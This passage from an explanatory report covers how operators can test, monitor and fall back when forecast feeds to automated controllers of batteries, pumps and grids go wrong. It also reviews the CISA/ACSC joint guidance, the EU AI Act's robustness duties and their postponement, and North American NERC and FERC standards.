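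Each comparison should start from the measured state of the real equipment. If the second run tracks its own simulated battery instead, that battery's charge soon differs from the real one's, and the two runs issue different commands even when their forecasts agree. Operators can measure how the effects add up over a whole day with a separate simulation, run after the actual values are known.

Like any check against a second supplier, this method misses errors common to both forecasts, because the two runs still agree. When the runs disagree, the independent forecast may be the faulty one. A few months of comparisons would show how much the plans normally differ, which would help the operator decide how large a difference should trigger the alarm.

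### A sensitivity test before deployment

An operator can learn most of this before the controller touches any equipment, using a simulator and a year of recorded forecasts and actual values:

1. Run the controller on the recorded forecasts, letting it re-plan as often as it will in service.
2. Repeat the run with one feed too high, too low, frozen, missing, an hour out of step or in the wrong units.
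3. Increase the error until the controller breaks a limit or exceeds an agreed cost.
4. Test errors that keep the same sign for hours, and the patterns that the sensitivity calculation shows to be expensive.
5. Repeat everything for the hardest conditions, such as the coldest week with one pump out of service.

The result should be a number for each feed and each limit. In the pumping example, with no correction, the tank stays above its minimum only if demand exceeds the forecast by no more than 8%. That margin rises to 15% if a pump that delivers 10 cubic metres an hour starts after two hours, and to about 22% if the pump is twice that size.

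Operators can also use these numbers to check whether an alarm would come in time. With demand 15% above forecast and no correction, the tank reaches its limit in less than six hours. If errors of that size are typical, the cumulative-sum test with h = 4 takes about eight hours on average to detect a persistent one. Even a well-designed error alarm would usually come too late, so that tank needs a larger margin or a faster check.

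### What happens after the alarm

A fallback should already exist when the alarm goes off. Repeating the last value received is a tempting choice and can be a bad one. If a price feed froze at −€500, the controller would go on treating electricity as almost free of limits and buy as much as it could. A better default depends on which mistake does more harm:

| Lost or doubtful input | Cautious default | Cost of this caution |
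|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | Steady production, or an idle battery | Lost savings or trading income |
| Water demand | High demand for the season | Extra pumping at expensive hours |
| Winter temperature for a load forecast | A colder day than usual | Power stations that run unnecessarily |
| Solar output | Little sun | Extra reserve |

If a second supplier has passed its own checks, its forecast will usually be better than any of these defaults. If the operator doubts a measurement of the equipment itself, a new forecast won't help, and they need an independent meter or a device such as a float switch.

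Fallbacks can cause problems when many sites use the same one. If ten thousand heaters lose a price feed at the same moment and all return to normal operation, they could change demand as abruptly as the price did. Random delays of a few minutes would spread the change out. Operators also need a rule for returning to the normal controller, such as requiring a full day of good data and a person's approval, so that sites don't switch back and forth when a feed alternates between good and bad.

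The cost of the fallback determines how many false alarms an operator can afford. In the German pumping simulation, the conventional schedule cost about €490 more over 36 hours than the best forecast-based one. If 19 false alarms a year each switched the pumps to the conventional schedule for 36 hours, the supplier would lose roughly €9,300, about 4% of the estimated yearly savings. A sensitive alarm would therefore cost the supplier little, but a battery owner who lost a day's trading with each false alarm might reasonably choose a higher threshold.

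### Joint advice from nine agencies

Voluntary guidance from CISA, Australia's ACSC and seven other agencies, published on 3 December 2025, recommends much of this in general terms. It covers AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

The agencies advise operators to begin testing on equipment built for the purpose. Operators can start with simple simulations, move to realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then continue testing in production. A sensitivity test fits easily into the early stages.

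Operators should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log the inputs and outputs, and define safe behaviour. For example, the agencies suggest using statistical process control, a family of methods that includes the cumulative-sum test, to find unusual results from a system that predicts maintenance. They apply these methods to the system's output, but an operator can apply them equally well to forecast errors.

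The advice on human oversight is stricter for AI that directly controls equipment, because problems can grow before anyone notices. The agencies want operators to limit how much AI controls equipment without a person involved. This is hard to apply literally to a battery that can change its bid every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A person can realistically approve only the exceptions, and the agencies suggest using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to decide when someone should step in. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to fall back on running a plant manually.

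Under the guidance on failsafes, operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, ensure that every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and add the new failure modes to their existing safety and incident plans.

The guidance never mentions weather, price or demand feeds. Its advice on data mostly concerns the plant's own data, such as keeping it confidential and using good records for training. It recommends pushing data out of the control network so that an AI system needs no permanent inbound connection. This is sensible protection against intruders, but a controller inside the plant that uses forecasts needs outside data to come in. The instructions to log inputs and prepare for inputs designed to mislead also apply to these feeds, but operators have to recognize this themselves.

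The guidance also focuses on machine learning and language models, though the agencies say it may be useful for other automation. An MPC controller with no learned parts can be just as sensitive to a false forecast, so operators should include it on the list.

### Binding duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their operating environment. Wrong data in a temperature or demand feed would fit that description.

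Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions and protect it against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to cause a mistake. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to make the system robust. The Article sets no numerical limit on sensitivity, so a provider could report high average accuracy without showing how the controller behaves under a persistent error.

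*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes ordinary changes in data from deliberate ones, and notes that a model's output can alter the data it later receives. For example, controllers that respond to prices can change those prices when enough of them react together. Article 15 of the Act specifically addresses such feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn in service, so that provision does not cover a heating controller with fixed rules.

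None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in service before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A pump controller that a private company installs in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for its whole life.

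The same regulation narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety still counts, even if its purpose is to optimise.

Whether the controllers in the earlier cases "malfunctioned" is arguable. A pump controller that empties a town's tank because of a false demand forecast has endangered people while working exactly as designed. An operator would be unwise to assume that this is not a malfunction, since the robustness duty also covers errors from the system's surroundings.

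### Which systems the Commission would include

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from its draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI that senses water pressure in a drinking-water network | AI that forecasts energy demand to optimise a grid, with safety functions handled separately |
| AI that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | AI that forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision |
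| AI that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water | AI that warns a control centre of possible outages as one of several safeguards |

The imbalance example comes closest to exogenous inputs. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead market players, lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability. It still leaves the system out because of the "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm". The Swiss simulation and Winter Storm Elliott show how a forecast error can matter through several intermediate decisions, and the Commission's test gives little weight to such indirect routes.

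The list could also, oddly, classify AI that looks for anomalies in grid data as high-risk but not the AI forecaster whose errors it is meant to find. Another of the Commission's examples excludes anomaly detection from the high-risk category when a human operator checks the results, and the two cases are hard to tell apart. A cumulative sum is simple arithmetic and would hardly count as AI.

These guidelines interpret the law but are not law themselves. The European Commission says their examples are incomplete and may change. Jones Day nevertheless expects market authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). Two other law firms read the draft as narrow. Cuatrecasas writes that, to count as high-risk, the AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure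 Spotlight* describes several conditions, all of which a system must meet. On that reading, the robustness duties would not apply to most forecasting and trading software, and operators could still choose whether to monitor its feeds.

### Mandatory standards and voluntary guidelines in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and enforces mandatory reliability standards for North America's large interconnected grids, under the oversight of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in the United States (Robb, 2026). In March 2026, FERC approved 11 updated cybersecurity standards that allow grid companies to use virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several separate systems (FERC, 2026). Such rules help keep intruders out of control systems, but they don't establish whether a forecast from a legitimate supplier is right.

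Standards for AI are still at the planning stage. NERC's draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), dated 5 August 2026, names AI tools, cloud technology and large computing loads as the main subjects for the next three years. NERC is due to finish nine projects before it switches, in the second half of 2027, to a new procedure for writing standards. These projects cover subjects such as cloud services and supply-chain risks, but none is specifically about AI tools. Progress can be slow, since 82% of first votes on draft standards failed in 2026.

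NERC also publishes voluntary guidelines. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes one from May 2026 on data centres and other large users whose demand can change very quickly. The guideline covers how sudden changes in demand affect the grid, whatever their cause, but not the data that a controller receives.

The closest North American advice on outside data is Dziho's presentation, which lists AI as a moderate risk for the Texas grid. It recommends making clear who is responsible for data, validating the data and having people review AI recommendations, within the existing NERC framework. Dziho adds that AI forecasts well when clean data is plentiful, which is "almost never the case".
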